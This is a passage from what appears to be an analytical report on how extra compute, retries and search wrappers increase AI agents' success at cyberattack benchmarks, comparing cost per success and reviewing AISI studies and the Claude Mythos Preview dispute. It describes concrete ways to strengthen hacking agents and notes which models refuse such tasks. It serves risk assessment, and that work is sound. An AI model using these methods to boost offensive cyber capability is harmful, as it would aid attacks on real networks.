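where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs $2 on average. If R is zero, the cost is infinite. The formula assumes independent attempts and a reliable way of recognising success. Any cost of checking belongs in C.

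As the budget for each attempt grows, cost per success typically falls at first and then rises. The following invented example has 100 attempts, each of which stops when it succeeds or reaches its cap:

| Cap per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 2 | $99 | $49.50 |
| $2 | 20 | $188 | $9.40 |
| $4 | 40 | $328 | $8.20 |
| $8 | 46 | $556 | $12.09 |

With a $1 cap, most attempts run out of money before they can finish, so nearly all the spending is wasted. At $4, many more have time to succeed. Beyond that, most of the money goes to attempts that are unlikely to succeed. The average cost per success starts to rise once an additional success costs more than the current average. The average of $12.09 does not show that raising the cap from $4 to $8 buys six more successes at $38 each.

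Repeated sampling is different, because each attempt is already long enough to succeed. In the previous section's benchmark, the model has a 5% chance per attempt on 40 tasks and no chance on the other 60. If each attempt costs $1 and the wrapper stops working on a task once it is solved, the average cost per solved task is $50 with one attempt per task, $57 with up to ten and $101 with up to fifty. This cost only rises as more attempts are allowed, because a growing share of the money goes to the 60 impossible tasks.

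Long attempts have another disadvantage: the model usually has to reread a growing history at each step. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) finds that an agent's cost rises faster than in proportion to its number of model calls. It compares methods by

−ln(1 − p)/c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and c is its cost. If attempts are independent, the method with the higher value gives the better chance of success for a fixed budget. Suppose a single answer costs 10 cents and succeeds 5% of the time, while an agent run costs $2 and succeeds 40% of the time. The values are about 0.51 and 0.26. For $2, twenty single answers have a 64% chance of including a correct one, compared with the agent's 40%. In the paper's own experiments, agents also gained more slowly than independent attempts by the same model at equal cost.

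Extra money may buy very little on the flat part of a curve. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), an evaluation of security agents, doubled one model's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 per task. The score rose by 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9. If actual spending also doubled, the cost per success nearly doubled.

Erol and colleagues found that majority voting and self-refinement, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, rarely justified their cost. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Neither technique uses an outside verifier, so a wrapper with good tests could do better.

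A high cost per success does not rule out misuse, because an attacker who needs only one success and values it highly may be willing to pay far more than the cheapest rate. McFadyen and colleagues argue that both ends of the curve matter for this reason, since the high end indicates what well-funded actors can do and the low end what people with few resources can do.

### The equal-spending control

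An evaluator can isolate the effect of a search wrapper by comparing it with the same model run in a plain loop on the same compute budget. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks in a plain loop with an ordinary budget, 42% in the same loop with ten times that budget, and 45% in a wrapper with the larger budget. The wrapper scores 15 points higher than the ordinary plain loop, but 12 of those points come from the extra compute and only 3 from the search method.

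Both numbers matter for misuse because the 45% indicates what an attacker with the wrapper could achieve, and the 3 points are what publishing the wrapper adds for an attacker who could already run a plain loop for longer.

For a fair comparison, the two systems need the same tools, instructions, feedback and rule for choosing the final answer. Each system's budget has to include abandoned branches and calls to the verifier. A plain loop may stop making progress long before its budget runs out. On FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, at least 92% of McFadyen and colleagues' unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving equivalent answers. The evaluator can use the rest of the budget for fresh runs and keep the best result, but this turns the control into repeated sampling, the simplest search wrapper, so it is useful to report the single long run as well.

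McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same total budget. At the largest budgets, the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions solved by at least one run rose from 41.7% with one run to 60.6% with ten. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten runs than with one. These figures assume that a correct answer is always selected if any run produces one. The study did not test branching or search guided by a verifier, so it can't show what those methods would add.

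*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested evolutionary search more directly. It compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first method, which sampled programs independently and kept the best, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second, which showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, matched or beat it on six. The comparison was imperfect because ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper models from the same family and was run only once per problem. Still, the results give little reason to attribute much of the gain to ShinkaEvolve's more complicated search procedure.

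Other comparisons favour search. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) used one model to write programs that control mobile networks, with 64 proposals per run for every method. Evolutionary search kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few proposals. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) compared methods on artificial optimisation problems. Monte Carlo tree search beat plain use of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 29 of 48 tasks with 50 steps each, and on 30 with 100 steps.

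These two studies held the number of proposals or steps equal, rather than the cost. An evolutionary prompt usually contains earlier programs, so each proposal can cost more than an independent one. That may explain some of the disagreement with Gideoni and colleagues, but the tasks also differed greatly. Search probably helps more on tasks where small changes to an earlier solution can improve it.

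### Unequal budgets and tuning

*TestEvo-Bench* (2026) shows how much unequal budgets can distort a comparison. It tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.7, in two scaffolds on writing software tests. With a target budget of $3 per task, Claude Code succeeded on 70.6% of tasks and SWE-Agent on 59.5%. When the researchers counted every task that had cost more than $1 as a failure, the figures fell to 44.2% and 18.8%, and the gap between the scaffolds grew from 11 points to 25. Comparing Claude Code at $1 with SWE-Agent at $3 would have put SWE-Agent ahead, although it did worse than Claude Code at each budget.

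*Beyond Success Rate* recommends comparing budgets by applying a lower cap to the same runs after they finish. This removes chance differences between runs, but it can't show how an agent would have adapted if it had known about the lower cap.

Benchmark-specific tuning can inflate measured uplift even when spending is equal. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for packing circles into a square include the best known result and advice on where to put the circles. Gideoni and colleagues reproduced ShinkaEvolve's published result in all three runs with these instructions, but in only one of three with minimal instructions. If a rival method does not get the same hints, the benefit of this human-supplied knowledge is wrongly attributed to the search.

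The formulation of the problem can matter even more. On another of the nine problems, where lower is better, search had improved the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the researchers reformulated the problem, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget.

Choosing a wrapper by its test score adds another bias. Gideoni and colleagues also examined automated searches for scaffolds that solve competition mathematics problems. These searches favoured scaffolds that had been lucky in a few noisy trials, and the winners' scores fell when the researchers evaluated them again. On new problems, every winner did worse than a simple majority vote. An evaluator can avoid this bias by finalising the wrapper before testing it on tasks not used in its design, and by putting comparable effort into tuning the plain loop.

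## What search adds on cyberattack tests

On most cyberattack tests, a model succeeds more often when it gets longer runs or more attempts, and the extra computing often costs only a few dollars. Most of the evidence is about these two changes rather than elaborate search methods. A few studies add tree or evolutionary search to a fixed model, and in the best controlled of them, search solved clearly more tasks than the same number of independent attempts.

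### Five ways to improve a hacking agent

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Boyi Wei, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with a little computing and no outside help, such as a stronger model. Their agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024 with 32 billion parameters. They tried five methods:

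- Repeated sampling: run the agent again from the start.
- More rounds: let each attempt continue for longer.
- Prompt refinement: after each failure, have the model write advice for the next attempt.
- Self-training: train the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
- Workflow refinement: have the model redesign the agent's scaffold, test each version on practice tasks and keep the best.

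Only self-training changes the model itself.

The tests were capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model succeeds by finding a hidden string. InterCode CTF comes from a competition for high-school students, NYU CTF has 200 university-level challenges, and Cybench has 40 challenges from four competitions. Repeated sampling and more rounds both raised success rates, with diminishing returns.

Wei and colleagues compared all five methods only on 36 InterCode tasks, with a total budget of 8 hours on an H100 graphics processor, which cost less than $36. Prompt refinement did best, with a relative improvement of more than 40%. The agent started from a 58% success rate in single attempts, so a 40% improvement raises it to about 81%, a gain of 23 percentage points or roughly eight more tasks.

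Part of the gain comes from comparing one attempt with many. The same budget would allow up to 33 ordinary attempts per task or 15 with prompt refinement, and the refined attempts still solved more tasks, so learning from failures helped beyond repetition alone. The exact figure matters less now because the model is two years old and the tasks were easy.

### Targets that cannot be reset

Repeated sampling and prompt refinement work only on tasks that can be reset, because both require repeated attempts on the same target. The other three methods can raise the chance of success on the first attempt, so an attacker could still use them on a target that locks accounts after a few failures.

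More rounds, self-training and workflow refinement helped less on a small budget. Adding rounds stopped helping after about 40. Self-training took 7.1 of the 8 hours, and each cycle of workflow refinement took about 2, so the budget covered only about three cycles. Self-training on just 33 successful attempts did improve the model's results on new tasks, but with longer training its attempts became more alike, which made repeated attempts less useful.

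Wei and colleagues measured the success rate of a single attempt on the same resettable challenges, not on a target where failed attempts have lasting effects. A real target might also react during that attempt, which could make extra rounds less useful or even counterproductive. The practice tasks also came from the same competition as the test tasks, whereas an attacker preparing for a particular company's network would rarely have practice material that close to the real target.

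Preparation can also help much stronger models. *SelfOp* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 200 practice tasks to improve an agent's written instructions, without changing the model or the rest of the scaffold. On CyberGym, where agents must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software, the improved instructions raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 49% to 67.5%. All the trial and error happens before the agent starts on a target, and the same instructions can be used on many targets.

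### Runs of up to 50 million tokens

The attempts in Wei and colleagues' study were short, usually 20 rounds. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular published results from much longer attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes runs of up to 50 million tokens on AISI's private tasks and up to 1,000 turns on Irregular's. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With the 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Average costs on Irregular's challenges ranged from under $1 for easy ones to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest.

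McFadyen and colleagues, who later analysed AISI's data, list 71 capture-the-flag tasks, so the 8% is only about six tasks. The overall trend has broader support. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, and all ten models in their analysis were still improving at 50 million tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The token budget doubles between four and five times over that range, and each doubling adds a little over 5 points. At that rate, the next 5 points would require another 50 million tokens. An attacker with a single valuable target could easily afford this. An evaluator pays far more, because running 71 tasks five times each at $10 per run costs about $3,550 per model.

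All these runs used a plain loop with context compaction and oracle feedback, without a search wrapper. The feedback is realistic here because an attacker can usually recognise a flag.

Other studies also find gains from larger budgets, though not in every case. In *Co-RedTeam* (2026), two Gemini models did better on Cybench when allowed more rounds. *Beyond Success Rate* found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark for defensive agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed. A substantially larger budget barely helped it, so running out of tokens is poor evidence that a model was close to succeeding.

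### How the budget changes estimated task length

AISI also summarises hacking ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. AISI fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which the success rate falls to 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

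These estimates depend heavily on the token budget. In July 2026, AISI reported that raising it twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the horizon of the most capable models about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The same increase lengthened one recent model's horizon about sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in AISI's set was 12 hours, so the estimate exceeds the length of any task tested unless AISI had added longer ones by July. Only six tasks were eight hours or longer. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

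A horizon is also hard to estimate when a model solves almost every task, because the data cannot show where its success rate would fall to 80%. AISI wrote in May that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The July estimates come from a penalised fit, a statistical method that avoids extreme curves. This method can produce an estimate even when scores are nearly perfect, but the estimate then depends partly on the strength of the penalty.

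The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. In February, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models released in the year before the July report, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

### Why newer models gain more

Older models often stopped making progress early in a run. They lost track of what they had found, recovered badly from mistakes and struggled to plan long tasks, so extra tokens mostly went to more unproductive work. AISI found that this began to change with models released around November 2025. It could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models rather than the scaffold, but newer models gained more than older ones with the same type of scaffold.

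McFadyen and colleagues divide progress between model generations into reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two of five attempts. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, newer models were better on all three, and the gains were larger on harder tasks, where small token budgets tend to cut attempts short. However, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

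These improvements could make simple retries less valuable, because a model that can correct its own mistakes benefits less from starting again. On all five of McFadyen and colleagues' benchmarks outside cybersecurity, newer models tended to gain less from splitting a budget across ten separate runs. McFadyen and colleagues did not make this comparison on the hacking tasks, so it is unclear whether the same is true there.

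### Attacks on simulated networks

Capture-the-flag tasks usually test one skill at a time. To test whole attacks, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues used data that Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) collected from this range for *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*.

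AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

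AISI reported in July that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no complete attacks. McFadyen and colleagues found that three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the other two had levelled off, the oldest at a low level and the newer version of Mythos Preview at a high one.

The ranges are easier than many real targets. The networks are small, the agent starts with access to them, and there are no active defenders or defensive tools. The agent is also not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once it had access, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones.

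The lack of defenders on these ranges matters particularly for search, because a longer run gives a defender more chances to notice the attack. Extra tokens could therefore help much less on a defended network. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its tests.

### Controlled tests of tree and evolutionary search

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative test of a search wrapper on hacking tasks. It applied evolutionary search to the agent's scaffold instead of to its answers.

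CyberEvolver begins with a very simple agent. When an attempt fails, the model diagnoses what went wrong and gives the attempt a progress score. It then writes several modified versions of the scaffold, changing the agent's instructions, its stored advice or the way it processes output. Each new version attempts the same target, and the next generation is built from those with the best scores. The search ends at the first success or after at most 16 attempts.

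Fan and colleagues compared this with 16 independent attempts by the unmodified agent. They tested four models in four settings: hacking competitions, penetration tests (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), and real vulnerabilities under two conditions. The table averages their results over all 16 combinations of model and setting.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 21.4% |
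| Up to 4 independent attempts | 28.0% |
| Up to 16 independent attempts | 29.5% |
| CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts | 43.0% |

Retries added about 8 percentage points, and evolutionary search added another 13.6. CyberEvolver did better in every combination, by between 5 and 39 points. The median gain was only about 10 points. The average is higher because one model improved by much more on a set of 33 tasks.

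The last 12 independent attempts added just 1.4 points. They all began with the same instructions and tended to fail on the same tasks. An agent with a modified scaffold can solve tasks that the original agent would almost never solve.

Learning from failures did not always beat making independent attempts. Fan and colleagues also tested ACE, which revises a single set of notes after each attempt. With the model Kimi-K2.5 and 16 attempts per target, ACE solved 54.5% of the penetration tests, compared with 60.6% for independent attempts and 72.7% for CyberEvolver. ACE did beat independent attempts on two other tests. It may have scored lower on the penetration tests because a misleading lesson in its only set of notes can spoil every later attempt, while CyberEvolver can drop the affected version. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping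 several versions.

CyberEvolver also used 17.5% fewer tokens on average than the 16 independent attempts. Some of this difference may come from CyberEvolver stopping at its first success, if the count for the independent attempts includes runs made after the task had already been solved. More importantly, Fan and colleagues did not compare CyberEvolver with one very long attempt on the same total budget, which AISI's results suggest could be competitive.

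There is weaker evidence for tree search. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, built an agent called PentestGPT v2 and measured its performance as they added one component at a time. Its tree search uses a selection rule like that of HyperMCTS, with a penalty for lines of attack that seem too difficult. With GPT-5.2, the results were:

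| Version | Web tasks solved | Machines taken over (of 13) | Network hosts taken over (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tree search added | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory added | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Tree search added 9 points on the 104 web tasks, more than the usual variation of 2 or 3 points between trials but less than the 14 points from better tools. The results on machines and hosts are too small to be reliable, since the number of machines varied by about one between trials. Deng and colleagues also did not keep spending equal across versions, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

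Each branch of this tree search is a possible line of attack, and the agent can switch between branches without resetting the target. An attacker could therefore use this kind of search on a target that cannot be reset, although any damage or alerts from earlier steps would remain. The search can abandon an approach too soon. On the one machine that PentestGPT v2 never took over, it dropped the right general approach after three failures because it could not distinguish an unfamiliar problem from a hopeless one.

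Better models may reduce the value of a clever scaffold, but the evidence is mixed. Deng and colleagues report that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in five older hacking agents narrowed the gap between them on the web tasks. The gap shrank by almost half relative to the weakest agent's score, but only from 12 points to 9 in absolute terms.

On very hard tasks, the model can matter far more than the scaffold. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave nine models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. In a plain loop, Mythos Preview gained full control on 18 flaws, and the other eight models on none. Reminders during the run and OpenAI's own scaffold each helped GPT-5.5 reach an intermediate stage more often, but it gained full control only with the scaffold, and on just one flaw. The same kind of reminders halved the number of flaws on which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached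 that stage, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Lee and Brumley did not test a search wrapper, but the weaker models often stalled well before the 300-turn limit, so a larger budget alone would probably not have closed the gap.

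## Whether a cheap model with search can match an expensive one

A cheap model can match an expensive one by making more attempts, as long as its price is low enough to make up for its lower chance of success. Suppose a cheap model succeeds in 2% of attempts at $0.05 each, and an expensive model in 50% at $2 each. The cheap model has the lower cost per success, but only if checking the results costs almost nothing:

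| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $0.05 | $2 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 50% |
| Cost per success, free checking | $2.50 | $4 |
| Cost per success, $1 per check | $52.50 | $6 |

If c is the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it and p the chance of success, the cost per success is (c + v)/p. The cheap model here is 40 times cheaper per attempt and 25 times less likely to succeed, so it costs less per success if checking is free. But each check costs the same for both models, and the cheap model needs 25 times as many. The two models cost the same per success when a check costs about 3 cents. Running a set of software tests can easily cost less than that, but a security expert's time costs far more, which makes the expensive model cheaper per success when an expert has to check each attempt.

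An unreliable verifier also hurts the cheap model more. Suppose the cheap model succeeds on 2% of attempts and the expensive one on 50%. If the verifier wrongly accepts 5% of failed attempts, about 29% of the cheap model's accepted results are right, compared with 95% of the expensive model's. If a target allows only one attempt, the cheap model has a 2% chance of success and the expensive one has a 50% chance, however much money is available.

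The cheap model's 2% success rate may also be an average over very different tasks. If it succeeds 10% of the time on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest, a success on that fifth costs only $0.50, assuming checking is free, but no amount of spending will produce a success on the others.

### Longer runs on hacking exercises

*Beyond Success Rate* has the most useful price comparison for hacking tasks. It tested a range of models on 39 Cybench challenges, and most models had 117 runs, three per challenge. All the models ran in a plain loop with the same tools and could submit up to three answers per run. Extra spending therefore bought longer runs, without branching or selection among attempts.

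DeepSeek v4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, solved 76.1% of challenges with a cap of $0.80 per run and 86.4% with a cap of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with the higher cap, at a lower cost per solve.

| Model | Cap per run | Solved | Refused runs | Published cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | $1.45 |
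| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 of 117 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | $3.18 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 of 117 | $1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 of 117 | $1.43 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | $0.75 | 43.9% | 0 of 114 | $3.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0.0% | 117 of 117 | – |

The published costs per solve are about three times too high by the usual definition. Each is the total bill for all three runs of each challenge, divided by the average number of challenges solved in one run. The bill must cover all three runs, because if it covered only one, DeepSeek v4 Pro would average about $1.70 per run, far above its $0.75 cap. Dividing by the number of successful runs instead gives about $0.39 for GPT-5.5 and $0.48 for DeepSeek v4 Flash at the higher cap, and the ranking stays the same.

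DeepSeek v4 Flash lost its price advantage because it needed many more tool calls for each solution. It averaged 145 calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5, and was still finding solutions after more than 800 calls, while most other models had stopped improving by about 50.

The $0.80 row comes from applying the lower cap to the finished $2.10 runs. When the researchers did the same with GPT-5.5, its score fell only to 91.5%. Raising the cap narrowed the gap between the two models from about 15 points to about 8 (95% interval 1.7 to 15.4). GPT-5.5 at $0.80 still did better than DeepSeek v4 Flash at $2.10. The paper gives the cost per solve at the lower cap only for DeepSeek, so it isn't clear which model was cheaper by that measure.

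The cheap model solved about 10 percentage points more of the challenges than Claude Opus 4.8, at less than half the cost per solve. Three other inexpensive models, Step 3.7 Flash, Qwen 3.5 Flash and GLM 4.7 Flash, did worse, solving only 26 to 40% with the same $2.10 cap.

Refusals complicate all of these comparisons. All seven of GPT-5.5's failures were refusals. Among the runs they didn't refuse, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the challenge in all 11 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 77 of 78. Cybench is too easy to show how far ahead these models are, since none of them could score much higher.

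After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. The researchers do not attribute the increase to verification alone, because the test date and OpenAI's own systems may also have changed. An attacker who cannot pass verification may get far more from DeepSeek v4 Flash, which never refused, than from a more capable model that usually refuses.

### Extra budget on defensive work

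The same paper tested defensive work with 31 questions from a public competition. The agents searched a company's security logs to reconstruct two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware attack. They earned points for correct answers and lost points for the hints they received after wrong answers.

Claude Opus 4.8 did best, earning 93.9% of the points with 603 tool calls in total. DeepSeek v4 Flash earned 73.0% with 4,450 calls, at nearly twice the cost per point. Doubling DeepSeek's $2.10 cap added less than a point, even though it made about 500 more calls.

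When the spending cap was doubled, the total cost fell slightly, from $43.50 to $39.29, so money rarely limited the agent. In the $2.10 runs, DeepSeek earned all its points on questions that cost no more than $0.80. Extra searches did not help once it had missed an important log entry. A separate limit of 250 messages also cut off 14 of its 93 runs at the higher cap, which may have lowered its score a little.

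The gap between the two models is also less certain than it looks. Given only the question and no access to the logs, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 55%. The competition data is old and public, so these models may have learned some of the answers in training. The researchers did not run this test on DeepSeek.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in important software. That restriction protects much less if a cheap public model can do the same with the right software around it.

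AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing security flaws, made this argument within days. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, tested small or cheap models on flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that each model received the function containing the flaw, with some background, and answered in a single call without tools.

All eight models found the flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. The smallest used only 3.6 billion parameters for each token and cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model, explained it fully and Kimi K2 explained most of it, but the other six did worse. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly, judged the OpenBSD code safe.

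Fort concluded that no single model is best at security work and that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". On this view, good software narrows the search, and one can then run a cheap model everywhere instead of an expensive one in a few chosen places.

A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD function after the developers had fixed it. Fort reran the test on both versions, three times per model. The six models with a full set of runs found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs on the fixed code. Three models made this error every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b never did.

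False alarms at that rate would make a detector useless on a large project. If 10 of 10,000 functions contained a flaw, and a model flagged all 10 along with two-thirds of the others, it would produce about 6,700 reports, only 10 of them real. Recently fixed code is probably an unusually hard test, since it looks so much like the flawed version. But even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false reports alongside the 10 real ones.

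### Hints and failed reproductions

Critics also objected that Fort had given the models too much help. He gave them the right function and often a hint about what to consider, and in the OpenBSD test the hint pointed towards the cause of the flaw. Fort acknowledged that the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. He argued that a well-designed system would isolate suspicious code anyway, but this first set of tests did not show that a cheap system could do so.

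*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, removed most of the help. It gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability. The models were DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3.6-plus and three leading closed models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model had eight runs per file. None of the 80 runs fully described the flaw, and only three gave a partly correct description as the main finding.

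Semgrep then gave the models only the relevant function. It wrote in its summary that no model reliably found the correct flaw, but its detailed results are more favorable. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. On OpenBSD, Claude Opus 4.6 identified at least two of the flaw's three elements in every run.

The wording of the prompt seems to matter a lot. DeepSeek R1 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three of Fort's repeat runs. With Semgrep's plainer instructions, it pointed to the right problem in at most four of eight runs and gave an empty answer in three.

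Semgrep's test is a fair reply to the claim that anyone can ask a cheap model to find such flaws, but it is weaker evidence against search. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, and eight failures are statistically compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. Anthropic's own search of OpenBSD with Mythos Preview took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000 in total. Semgrep also accepts that a model that needs ten runs can still be worthwhile if it costs a tenth as much.

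Vidoc Security, another security company, got better results by dividing the code into pieces. Its report, *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each detected the FreeBSD flaw in three of three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models were only partly successful on two other showcased flaws, in the programs FFmpeg and wolfSSL. Claude Opus 4.6 had missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight of Semgrep's whole-file runs, so the workflow probably made much of the difference. But neither model is small or especially cheap, so these results show that software can help a strong public model but provide little evidence about weak ones.

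Semgrep argues in *Mythos*, an article about the wider debate, that finding a flaw after someone else has announced it means little unless the rate of false alarms is known. It also matters whether the method works on other flaws. This seems right, and it applies to Vidoc Security's results as much as to AISLE's first tests.

The companies in this dispute all have a commercial interest in its outcome. AISLE benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model, and Anthropic benefits if they believe its model is exceptional. Semgrep reports that filtering code with conventional software before asking a model works better than giving the model whole files, and calls this result "not unwelcome". These interests are a reason to rely more on the detailed results, most of which the companies published, than on the headlines.

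### Scanning a whole operating system

AISLE's next test dealt with the most serious objection, that someone had already told the models where to look. Fort, in *System Over Model*, describes a deliberately simple scanner that looks at every file in a project. For each file, a cheap model goes through three stages:

1. It writes a short security briefing on what the file does and where outside input enters.
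2. It looks for flaws, using that briefing and examples of common mistakes.
3. It reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and then decides whether to keep it.

Scanning this way is closely related to repeated sampling, but the scanner makes one attempt at each of thousands of files rather than many attempts at one problem. The cheap model also acts as the verifier.

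Fort first tried the scanner on the whole file containing the FreeBSD flaw, before and after the fix, using six models with three runs per model on each version. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs on the original code and wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 on the fixed code. Three of the models had also been in the earlier test, where they detected the flaw in all nine runs and raised four false alarms. This time they detected it in six runs and raised one false alarm. The review stage probably removed most of the false alarms and some of the real detections, although the instructions and the amount of code had also changed.

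The full scan covered about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system. It took ten hours and used GPT-5.4-nano, which was OpenAI's cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. Fort then examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores more closely, with help from coding assistants.

Some of the findings were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug and prepared a fix. Another finding, a memory error about 26 years old, went to the FreeBSD security team, which was still assessing its severity when Fort published the results. So a very cheap model can find unknown bugs in important software without anyone pointing it to the right function.

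Fort's results do not show that the scanner can find everything Mythos Preview found. He does not report that it rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw. He also tried it on 15 flaws that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It reliably detected only a handful, and some of the others were not found by any model. More runs could help find flaws that a model detects one time in three, but not those it never recognises.

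All the computing for this work, including a scan of OpenBSD and the tests on known flaws, cost less than $100. That excludes the closer review. At $100 an hour, an engineer spending an hour on each of 35 findings would cost $3,500, more than 35 times as much as the computing. The total could still be a good price for a defender or an attacker to pay for unknown flaws in an operating system. Searching with a cheap model and checking its best findings with something more expensive also avoids the worst of the costs calculated at the start of this section, because only a few results need the expensive check.

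AISLE later made the stronger claim that its system was outperforming Mythos in several tests, as Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June. Fort makes the case from public security advisories in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. By his count, AISLE and Anthropic each had three credited flaws in FreeBSD. In one OpenSSL release, advisories credited AISLE with five flaws and Anthropic with one, which AISLE had also reported.

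These findings, which maintainers confirmed, are much better evidence than the tests on isolated functions. But they compare two organisations' records rather than two systems given the same budget. Anthropic may have put little effort into OpenSSL, and the advisories don't show how much computing or expert time AISLE used. AISLE's full system is also far more elaborate than the simple scanner, so its record doesn't show what an attacker could do with a cheap model and little time.

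### Building a working exploit

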